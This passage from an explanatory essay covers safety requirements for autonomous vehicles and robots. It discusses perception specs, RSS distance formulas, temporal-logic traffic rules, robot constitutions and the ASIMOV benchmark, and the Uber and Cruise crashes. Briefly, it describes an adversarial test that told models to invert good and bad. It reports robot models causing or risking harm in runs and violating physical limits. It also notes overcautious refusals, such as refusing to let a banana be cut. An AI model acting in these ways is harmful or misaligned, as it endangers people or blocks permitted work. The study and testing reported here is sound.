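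York's publications differ on how much existing approaches have to change. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining safety requirements* says "essentially standard approaches" should work in most cases. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, think traditional approaches won't be sufficient for machine learning. They also find that neither SACE nor AMLAS, both of which have Hawkins as lead author, explains in detail how to write a good requirement for a learned part. They seem to be right about learned parts, because of how those parts acquire their behaviour.

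A programmer who writes ordinary software can define "pedestrian" once and use the definition everywhere, but a learned detector generalises from thousands of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, so in practice the images are much of the specification. The people marking the images have to decide whether a patient on a trolley or a hand holding a door open counts as a pedestrian. The same person may also label the same thing differently at different times. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. A structured labelling tool improved consistency.

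The supplier therefore also needs requirements on the data. Under AMLAS, these requirements cover whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the hospital, images of city pavements taken from the height of a car would not be very relevant. A set with no wheelchairs would be incomplete, and one with three wheelchairs among ten thousand people on foot would be badly balanced.

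Recall, a common performance measure, is the share of the people present whom the detector finds. A detector with 99.9% recall is still unsafe if the people it misses are the patients lying on the floor. A person's location also matters, since missing someone behind a glass partition does no harm. Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that high recall doesn't directly translate into safe operation, and that suitable measures often have to be specific to the application.

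Developers can still specify part of what they want. One proposal describes a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe, which at least rules out some shapes. Another uses human sight as the standard, so if a driver could still recognise an object in a distorted image, the software should too.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, suggest working backwards from the controller. The developers first define which situations are safe, then find every description of the surroundings that would lead the controller to keep the machine safe. They require the perception software to produce one of those descriptions, which doesn't have to be true. If the robot stops for trolleys as well as people, it can mistake a nurse for a trolley without harm, but it would be dangerous to report an empty floor. For the purpose of stopping, the supplier could replace "person" with "any object more than five centimetres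 wide", which is much easier to specify and test. This wouldn't help with the bed team, whom the robot still has to recognise. Rueß and Burton say that the idea needs testing on difficult real systems.

### A case study from the road

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive safety requirements in full for a system that keeps a car centred in its lane on an American highway. The car travels at 31 metres a second, and a learned model finds the lane markings in camera images.

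They begin with a conventional requirement that the detector shall output the positions of markings when they are visible. This does not specify how accurate the positions must be or how often the detector may fail. Their own template adds a measure, a limit, the number of frames over which the limit applies, a permitted probability of failure, a confidence level and the relevant driving conditions.

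| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Don't misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row |
| Learned model | Accuracy of at least 88.9%, recall above 91.0%, precision above 99.5% |

Precision is the share of reported markings that are real. It has the strictest limit of the three, partly because a false marking can make the car steer out of its lane.

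The upper levels are persuasive, but the last step is weaker. Shahbeigi and colleagues start from a limit of 94 consecutive frames without a detection and calculate that up to 79.8% of all frames may lack one. This treats the frames as independent, since 0.798 to the power of 94 is about 6 in 10 billion, their target. Frames would not be independent on a stretch of road with worn paint. They do assume that wrong answers persist, and find that at most 2.7% of frames may be wrong. They then allow for other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests, and settle on the 88.9% accuracy in the table, which permits about four times as many errors. They leave the full derivation to later work.

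A requirement can also easily change meaning when it is turned into a test. To enforce the 0.66-metre limit on position, they require the model's mean squared error to stay below 0.66 metres. But squared error is measured in square metres, and a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, so a model could pass this test and still exceed the limit.

Shahbeigi and colleagues require developers to remove, before release, any failure that the same input triggers every time. An acceptable failure rate cannot allow for these failures, because the chance of failure on that input is 100%. If validation reveals a failure that engineers can reproduce, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and developers have to repeat the safety process. For the hospital's supplier, a detector that always misses the same nurse in the same dark coat at the same door has failed, even if it finds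 everyone else.

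## Required behaviour written as formal rules

The requirements for the hospital robot were carefully worded English sentences, and most of industry still writes requirements that way. An engineer can instead write a rule in mathematics or logic, so that a computer can decide whether a given behaviour obeys it. The computer can then check millions of simulated trips, or prove that a design never breaks the rule under stated assumptions. It can also find rules that contradict each other before anyone builds the machine. But someone has to define every term using things the machine can measure, and an exact definition can still be wrong. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, add that many practitioners find formal logic counter-intuitive, although it has had some successes, including a driverless airport shuttle.

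### A formula for following distance

The best-known formal rules for driving are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They thought it hopeless to prove safety by counting miles driven, partly because any change to the planning software would mean restarting the count.

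They turned the legal duty of care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not take right of way that others haven't given, it must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

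- *d* is the minimum safe gap, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards.
- *B* is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

The formula covers the worst case within those limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes as gently as the rule allows. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s².

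| Part of the calculation | If *b* is 4 m/s² | If *b* is 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car travels while responding | 10.3 m | 10.3 m |
| Rear car brakes from 21 m/s to a stop | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
| Front car's stopping distance, subtracted | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The minimum is large enough for this braking to prevent a collision each time the gap closes, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or reverse. With several cars nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

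### How much rests on the assumptions

The proof is equally valid for a gap of 40 metres and one of 22. Suppose a car keeps the 22-metre gap because its makers assumed braking of 6 m/s², but wet leaves reduce its braking to 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the car in front at about 12 metres a second, or 44 km/h, because the proof's premise about braking was false on that road.

Choosing the most cautious value for everything isn't practical either. If all cars are 4.5 metres long, a full lane can carry about 2,700 an hour with 22-metre gaps but only 1,600 with 40-metre gaps. If the rear car had to assume the front car could stop instantly, the gap would be 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ for ice or for human drivers.

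IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in a set of scenarios (IEEE, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*). The assumptions concern how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022), so a developer has to consider, for example, how hard the car in front might brake. But Salem and colleagues note that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers, and doesn't settle how the operating context should affect the assumptions. Later guidance from IEEE (2024) describes ways to find values for the assumptions, update them as a situation develops and check them.

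Two manufacturers could follow all of this and still keep different distances. In the example, the assumption that nearly halved the gap was about the car's own brakes, whereas IEEE 2846 is about other road users. A regulator who wants to know whether a car's following distance is safe should ask for all the values and the evidence for each, including braking tests on wet roads.

Another criticism of RSS, reported by Sogokon and colleagues, is that it focuses more on whether a car is to blame for an accident than on whether the accident happens. The fifth rule partly answers this by requiring a car to avoid, where it can, accidents that others would cause. But most of the mathematics defines who responded improperly, which may matter little to an injured passenger.

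### Translating a traffic rule into temporal logic

The distance formula applies at a single moment, but many traffic rules concern the order of events. Temporal logic can express these rules with operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "in the next moment" (X). Some versions add time limits, so that ◇[0,10] means "within ten seconds".

Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers must not cross a solid white line on their side of the centre of the road. One exception allows them to cross if necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. To write this as a formal rule, an engineer first names facts that the car can measure. *Over* means part of the car is across the line, *stopped* means the vehicle ahead is stationary, and *clear* means nothing is coming the other way. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

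| Step | Formula | In English |
|---|---|---|
| State the ban | □ ¬over | The car is never over the line |
| Add the exception | □ (over → (stopped ∧ clear)) | Whenever the car is over the line, the vehicle ahead is stationary and the road is clear |
| Fix the moment | □ ((¬over ∧ X over) → (stopped ∧ clear)) | Both conditions are true just before the car crosses |
| Require a return | □ (over → ◇[0,10] ¬over) | Within ten seconds of being over the line, the car is back |

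The third step is needed because the Code doesn't specify when the road has to be clear. Under the second formula, a car that was halfway past would break the rule as soon as an oncoming vehicle appeared, even if it had plenty of time to finish. The ten-second limit is the engineer's own addition.

Suppose a double-parked van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. If the engineer had stopped at the first formula and also required the car to reach its destination eventually, a computer could show that no behaviour satisfies both rules while the van stays there. It is much better to find this conflict during design than in traffic.

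The exception allows the automated car to pass the van, but the car may also overtake a whole queue at a red light on the wrong side of the road, because those cars are stationary too. A human driver would understand that "if necessary" rules this out, but the formula omits those words. *Clear* must also be defined as a distance. If passing the van takes 6 seconds and 30 metres, an oncoming car at 30 miles an hour covers another 80 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for at least 110 metres. On a bend where the sensors' range is only 60 metres, the car would have to wait.

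The choice of logic also limits which requirements an engineer can write. Sogokon and colleagues note that linear temporal logic, used for the first three formulas, can't express "it is always possible for the robot to reach" a given place. Expressing this requires a logic that describes branching futures. An engineer would need such a logic to require that a car always have somewhere safe to pull in.

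### Ranking rules that conflict

When no behaviour satisfies every rule, logic alone doesn't determine which rule the car should break. Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, proposed rulebooks in 2019 as a way to choose. A rulebook measures how badly a manoeuvre violates each rule and ranks the rules by importance. One manoeuvre is better than another if, for every rule it violates more badly, it violates a more important rule less badly.

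For the van, suppose a developer ranks four rules, shown in the columns below with the most important on the left. The developer wants a metre of clearance from the van and doesn't want the car to block traffic for more than a minute. If nobody intervenes, the van will stay for 20 minutes.

| Manoeuvre | Forces an oncoming car to brake | Clearance shortfall | Time blocked beyond 1 minute | Distance over the line |
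|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | No | 0 | 19 min | 0 |
| Cross at once | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.2 m |
| Wait for a gap, then squeeze past | No | 0.7 m | 0 | 0.5 m |
| Wait for a gap, then pass with a metre to spare | No | 0 | 0 | 1.2 m |

The first column rules out crossing immediately, the second rules out squeezing past, and the third rules out waiting for the van to leave, so the car waits for a gap and passes with a metre to spare. If the developer swapped the last two columns, the car would sit behind the van for 20 minutes. A developer can also leave two rules unranked. The rulebook then doesn't determine which of those two manoeuvres the car should make until someone, perhaps a city's regulator, decides which rule matters more.

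The main alternative to a strict ranking is to add up weighted penalties, but then a long enough delay could outweigh a collision. A strict ranking prevents this but ignores how large each violation is. If the rule required one metre of clearance and the road left room for only 99 centimetres, the car would wait 20 minutes rather than pass one centimetre too close. The developer could ignore shortfalls of less than ten centimetres, but someone would have to justify that threshold too.

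### Why law resists translation

Many words in traffic law are vaguer than "clear". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the duty of care as a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that depends on changing social norms and that courts clarify one accident at a time. Sogokon and colleagues discuss a German rule that a driver moving left to overtake must not endanger anyone following. Researchers who translated it into a formal rule had to decide what "endangered" meant.

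An engineer might say that the car behind is endangered if it has less than the RSS minimum gap. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, and one moves into the lane 30 metres ahead of the other. If the engineer assumes that the follower will brake at 4 m/s², the gap should be at least 40 metres, so the manoeuvre is illegal. Assuming 6 m/s² makes it legal, so choosing the braking rate also means interpreting the law.

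Many exceptions also go unstated because people can usually work them out. Salem and colleagues consider a pedestrian who wants to cross the road just beside a marked crossing. A developer might reasonably assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child may think the crossing gives them right of way. Human drivers slow down for the child without a rule that covers this case, but a developer has to think of it in advance.

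Vague law is useful because it lets a court consider circumstances that no legislator foresaw. A formal rule requires someone to decide those cases in advance, and that person is often an engineer at the manufacturer. This is a good reason to make the decision visible, and perhaps to have a regulator approve it.

### Formalised traffic law and the choices behind it

Researchers have nevertheless translated useful parts of the law. Salem and colleagues cite four groups that put German traffic rules directly into formal logic. In aviation, Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that used an automatic checker to test a model of an uncrewed aircraft's controller against Britain's Rules of the Air. The researchers translated three short passages of the roughly 15,000-word document, including the one requiring two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. Sogokon and colleagues consider it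 impractical to formalise the whole document. Even if software did all the translating, people would still have to choose between possible readings of the rules. The checker's results would also apply to the real aircraft only if the model resembled it closely enough.

Salem and colleagues focus on recording those choices. Their method uses an ontology, a machine-readable map of concepts and how they relate. The ontology links each manoeuvre the vehicle may perform to its conditions, assumptions and source, such as a paragraph of the traffic code. For the van, an entry might link "may cross the line after one minute" to the Highway Code, to the passengers' wish to arrive, and to an assumption that the van's driver won't return soon. If a court later interprets the Code differently, the developer can find every rule that depends on the old reading.

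Software can also search the ontology for contradictions. It can't determine whether an interpretation is right, but a lawyer could read the entry and object to it without reading the car's code. When Salem and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios under German law, they found that writing down the assumptions helped identify and deal with gaps in the specification. Two scenarios are a small test, and a city would need many entries.

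### Principles in ordinary language

A newer approach leaves the rules in English and has an AI model interpret them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a set of such rules a robot constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They place the constitution at the start of the text given to a model that can process both language and images, and the model judges whether an instruction would violate the constitution.

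People can write a constitution by hand, but the team also generated rules from pictures. For each ordinary photograph of a home or office, one model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Software merged the rules, then looked for situations where each rule would give a bad result, and amended the rule. For example, a robot that must never injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

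The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which has about three million instructions, some based on American hospital injury reports. Nearly all are for training. The validation set has 2,273, and about half of those have human labels. A model's score is the percentage of its judgements that match people's. The team also ran an adversarial test, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution.

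| Constitution | Normal test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Short "good person" rules, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. In the normal test, the long constitution added only four points, and the comparison is uneven because the model without a constitution had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. The long constitution helped much more when the model's own values were unreliable. But it is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, so few hospital managers would read it before approving the robot.

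*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the benchmark, with 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with physical limits. In the image test, a model might be told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms and asked to point to objects it can safely pick up. The best models of the time recognised the type of injury risk in about 92% of the written scenarios, but did worse on video. Models violated the physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Training a robotics model on just 200 more examples gave it a lower violation rate than any of the major models tested.

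Newer models have improved. Graesser and Xu (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google DeepMind's robotics models were 6% better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks in text and 10% better in video. In July, Hansen and Xu (2026) reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* further gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The new model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and had it resume once the area was clear. Parada (2026) introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when unsure. Even so, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

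*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models that control robots. On tasks designed to be hazardous, the models caused or risked harm in 9% to 77% of runs, but a written safety policy combined with checks on each action reduced the rate for all six.

### Which kind of rule can be checked

One of those models dropped a phone into a bowl of water. A formal rule about collisions would not have prevented this, because the arm could reach the bowl without hitting anything. An engineer could add a rule about phones and water, then another about milk and power strips, but could never list every such case. A constitution can cover them all with a sentence about not damaging people's belongings.

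Checking whether the robot obeys that sentence is difficult. A formal rule always gives the same verdict for the same measurements, and an engineer can sometimes prove that the design will comply in every case the mathematical model covers. Under a constitution, the verdict depends on how an AI model reads the words. When Sermanet and colleagues showed their system a banana and a knife, it refused to allow cutting because a rule protected fragile items. The system cited the rule, so a person could see what had gone wrong and amend the rule. But developers can only estimate how often such mistakes happen by testing samples, and they may need to repeat the tests whenever they change the AI model. Constitutions can also contain conflicting rules, and unless someone ranks them, the AI model has to settle each conflict itself.

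An accuracy of 87.7% means roughly one wrong judgement in eight. The benchmark's questions are harder than most situations a robot meets, so this doesn't predict the error rate in a hospital, but it is far from the robot supplier's target of one missed person in a million approaches. Formal rules are clearly the better choice for distances, speeds and forces, which sensors can measure.

Handling the double-parked van requires both kinds of rule. A model that interprets ordinary language may recognise the hazard lights and the driver carrying a parcel, and infer that the van isn't queuing. It will sometimes be wrong, so a formal rule should still require 110 metres of clear road before the car crosses the line. If the model mistakes a queue for a parked van, the car might overtake people waiting at a red light, but it shouldn't pull out in front of an oncoming car that its sensors detect.

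## When the specified behaviour is not the behaviour that was needed

The car waiting behind the double-parked van has a rule about clear road. If nobody has written one about the van's driver stepping out with a parcel, the car can obey all its rules and still hit the driver. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call the difference between what people intend and what the specification states the semantic gap, and trace it to three sources:

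- **The surroundings are complex.** Nobody can describe a city street completely, and it keeps changing, partly because people behave differently once driverless cars are about.
- **The machine is complex.** It has to combine sensors with different weaknesses, and its incomplete picture of the world limits what it can respond to.
- **People hand decisions over to the machine.** Without a driver to fall back on, the specification has to cover situations that people used to handle by judgement, including those where no completely safe option exists.

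One medical example is AI Clinician, software that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 states based on 48 recorded variables. While doctors want to cure the patient, the software looks for doses likely to move the patient towards a better-scoring state. A doctor can see that a patient already has too much fluid, but the software has only the recorded numbers and may recommend more.

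Verification can't reveal a missing requirement. If a machine needs 501 requirements and its developers write only 500, it can pass the tests for all 500 and still be unsafe.

Developers try to narrow the gap by keeping the machine in places they know well, using several kinds of sensor, and having a person supervise. Uber took all three measures in Tempe, Arizona.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself around an 11.2-mile loop that the company had mapped in advance, with a safety driver on board. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner (lidar). It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs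 the last seconds from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
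| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed her label, it stopped using its record of where she had been, so it couldn't tell that she was walking across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing only while it kept recognising them as a pedestrian, and it never recognised her as one. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

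Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it didn't alert the driver when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe.

By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within Uber's limits on braking, a distance it covers in just over two seconds. It had detected her more than three seconds before it came that close, but because of its early mistakes it recognised the emergency too late to stop. Immediate braking at Uber's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing the delay alone would have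 reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

The safety driver was looking down, towards the place where she had put her phone, for five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had done the same for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and finds that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blames Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly, and failing to counter the complacency that automation tends to produce. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). It had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

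The software reported no sensor or system failures. The unstable labels were a performance insufficiency, since the software failed at a task its designers had set it. The designers had specified both the delay and the rule against braking just to reduce harm. The lost tracking history is harder to classify. The tracker worked as designed, so the fault was in that component's specification. But if Uber had required the whole car to avoid people crossing anywhere, the same tracker would have implemented that requirement badly.

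Two requirements were missing:

- When a person, or anything that could be a person, is moving towards the car's path, the car shall slow down in time to avoid them, wherever they are crossing.
- If the car cannot avoid a collision, it shall brake as hard as the road allows.

Uber could have foreseen both. Streetsblog USA reports that pedestrians had crossed at that stretch before, although the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away. The software had some ability to predict such a crossing, so Uber's designers must have foreseen part of the problem. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence about how the software would handle a future crash, because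 the engineers had already studied this one, but it suggests that they could have made the changes earlier.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in a traffic lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

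Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on the crash, which includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. According to Exponent, the car's response depended partly on where its software located the collision. If the software had registered a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. But just before the impact the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. After a side collision, the car was designed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map the software placed it in another, so it kept driving. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected the mismatch in wheel speeds. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

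Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The car's wrong estimate of the pedestrian's location was a performance insufficiency, and the map error was a mistake in the data. But the specification allowed a car that had just hit what might be a pedestrian to drive off based on a single estimate of where that person was. Even if she had been beside the car, she could have fallen under a rear wheel, so a perfect implementation of the specification would still have been dangerous.

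The missing requirement could read: "After a collision with anything that could be a person, the car shall not move until the car or a remote operator has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath." Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. A stationary car blocks traffic, and Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to have its cars move out of the way. A short wait for a remote operator still seems acceptable. The requirement would need an exception for a car that stops on a level crossing or catches fire.

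Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", and few analysts would have listed the exact sequence involving the Nissan. Cruise could still have foreseen the need to check for a person under the car, because someone may be there after any collision, however it began. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman also criticises what the car did before it hit her. While she was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect them. The car then did not treat the Nissan's collision with her as a warning. Exponent concluded that the car may have been unable to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to that collision. This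 is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, which show that braking 0.78 seconds before the car's impact would have prevented it. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before that impact. A human driver might well have reacted too late, but a requirement to brake when someone is hit in the next lane would have given the robotaxi about two seconds to spare.

### Ways to validate requirements

To find a missing requirement, developers need a source of information other than the requirements they have already written.

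Developers can ask people with different experience to review the requirements. A paramedic could have told Cruise that people get trapped under cars, and a Tempe resident could have told Uber where people cross. Review was probably the best chance of finding both missing requirements, because each can be stated in a sentence and understood without data. But reviewers can all overlook the same thing, and developers can dismiss a good suggestion as far-fetched. Koopman warns against letting developers' sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering. Experts also can't always say how they make decisions. Burton and colleagues point out that a doctor's explanation of a choice may be a rationalisation produced afterwards.

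Simulating the specified behaviour can expose bad consequences before anyone builds the machine. If the hospital's supplier had simulated "stop whenever a person comes within one metre" with a team pushing a bed, it would have seen the robot block the corridor. However, a simulation contains only what its makers put in. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, but the model assumed ideal sensors and a person walking in a straight line at a constant speed. A simulation of Cruise's pull-over that always gave the software the pedestrian's true position would not have revealed the problem.

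Developers can also check whether the requirements would have prevented past incidents, but Uber's own records would have misled them. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37. An engineer who relied on this list might well have worried more about unnecessary braking than about braking too late. Records of crashes by human drivers cover far more miles and include many pedestrians hit away from crossings, but they won't include mistakes that only a machine makes.

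Injury counts can be uncertain. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, but NHTSA later counted three pedestrian collisions with injuries in the company's data. The two counts may cover different vehicles or periods.

Trials can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, though rare ones may take a long time to appear. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. By the rule of thumb from the robot detector's tests, 50,000 trips without a death show only that the death rate is probably below about one per 17,000 trips. At 100 trips a day, that could still mean a death every five or six months. A safety driver who intervenes early can also hide a gap in the specification, unless engineers work out what the car would have done without the intervention.

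Testing a system can itself be dangerous. Following AI Clinician's advice to test it might harm patients, so its developers instead estimated how its recommendations would have compared with doctors' past decisions. To do this, they had to model each doctor as considering only the patient's current recorded state and ignoring the patient's history.

### Whether AI changes the problem

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that safety engineering should start from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, whether or not it uses AI. Much of the uncertainty comes from the open world, which is just as unpredictable for a car with hand-written software. Analysts can therefore identify hazards and define safe behaviour before anyone decides how to build the car. They need to ask only afterwards whether a broken part, a poor sensor, a learned model or a gap in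 the specification could cause each hazard.

Suppose a car is passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car's specification has no requirement covering hidden areas that might contain people, so the car drives too fast to stop. The omission is the same whether a programmer wrote the driving software or a model learned to drive from examples. Once developers have found it, they can write a requirement for the AI to address it, such as that the training data must include labelled hidden areas. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, assumes that developers have requirements for the whole system before they begin work on the AI, but it gives no method for connecting those requirements to that work.

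The opposing view is that machine learning adds a gap of its own. Nolte and colleagues cite Koopman's slogan that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The "Vee" is the traditional process in which engineers break requirements into increasingly fine detail, then test the finished parts against them. In a learned component such as the hospital robot's detector, training examples replace the most detailed requirements. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that learning looks like a convenient answer to the semantic gap, because a model can learn tasks that nobody can specify. But developers then have to show that the model learned what they intended. A model might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, even though a person could see no difference between the frames. There is no faulty line in a specification that an engineer could find and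 correct.

The two crashes mostly support starting from behaviour. Uber's delay and Cruise's different responses to front and side collisions were design choices, and a car without AI could have had the same rules. Cruise used deep learning to predict the pedestrian's movements, but a requirement to slow down for anyone in a crosswalk would have applied however confident the prediction was. The changing labels in Tempe are better evidence for the other side, because a requirement to avoid people wherever they cross would have shown that the labels mattered, but not how to make them stable.

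The disagreement is narrower than the slogan suggests. Nolte and colleagues accept that learned models bring particular risks, including opaque reasoning and large changes in output after small changes in input. McDermid and colleagues take the middle position that existing safety processes still apply but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) also proposes extending conventional methods, and claims only that this may partly close the gaps.

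It is better to start from behaviour, because training data will cover an unwritten requirement only by luck. But developers then have a harder job at the end, which is to check that the trained system meets the requirement. The hospital's supplier can write that the robot shall never drive into a person lying on the floor, which clearly includes a patient under a blanket. If the supplier then trains the detector on a thousand pictures of fallen patients, nobody can tell from the pictures whether it will recognise that patient. The supplier has to test it with a person lying under a blanket, preferably with the robot's stop button within reach.

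## Safety at release and safety in later life

If the robot stops for the person under the blanket and passes its other tests, the hospital can start using it. The supplier then has design-time evidence that the robot meets its requirements with new brakes, in the building as it is now. But the hospital needs the robot to keep meeting its requirements for ten years. Even if the robot never learns from experience, the robot, its surroundings and the requirements can all change in that time.

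### What changes after release

The robot changes through wear, repair and software updates. If wear reduces its braking from 1.0 to 0.7 metres per second squared, it takes longer to stop, and anyone walking towards it gets closer before it stops.

| What uses up the gap | New brakes | Worn brakes |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 2.08 m | 2.77 m |
| The robot travels while it reacts | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
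| The robot brakes | 0.50 m | 0.71 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 3.08 m | 3.98 m |

The allowance for three camera frames adds 0.78 metres, for a total of 4.76 metres. But the supplier required the camera to give a usable image only up to 4 metres. The worn brakes have made that requirement inadequate, although the camera and the software work as they did on the first day.

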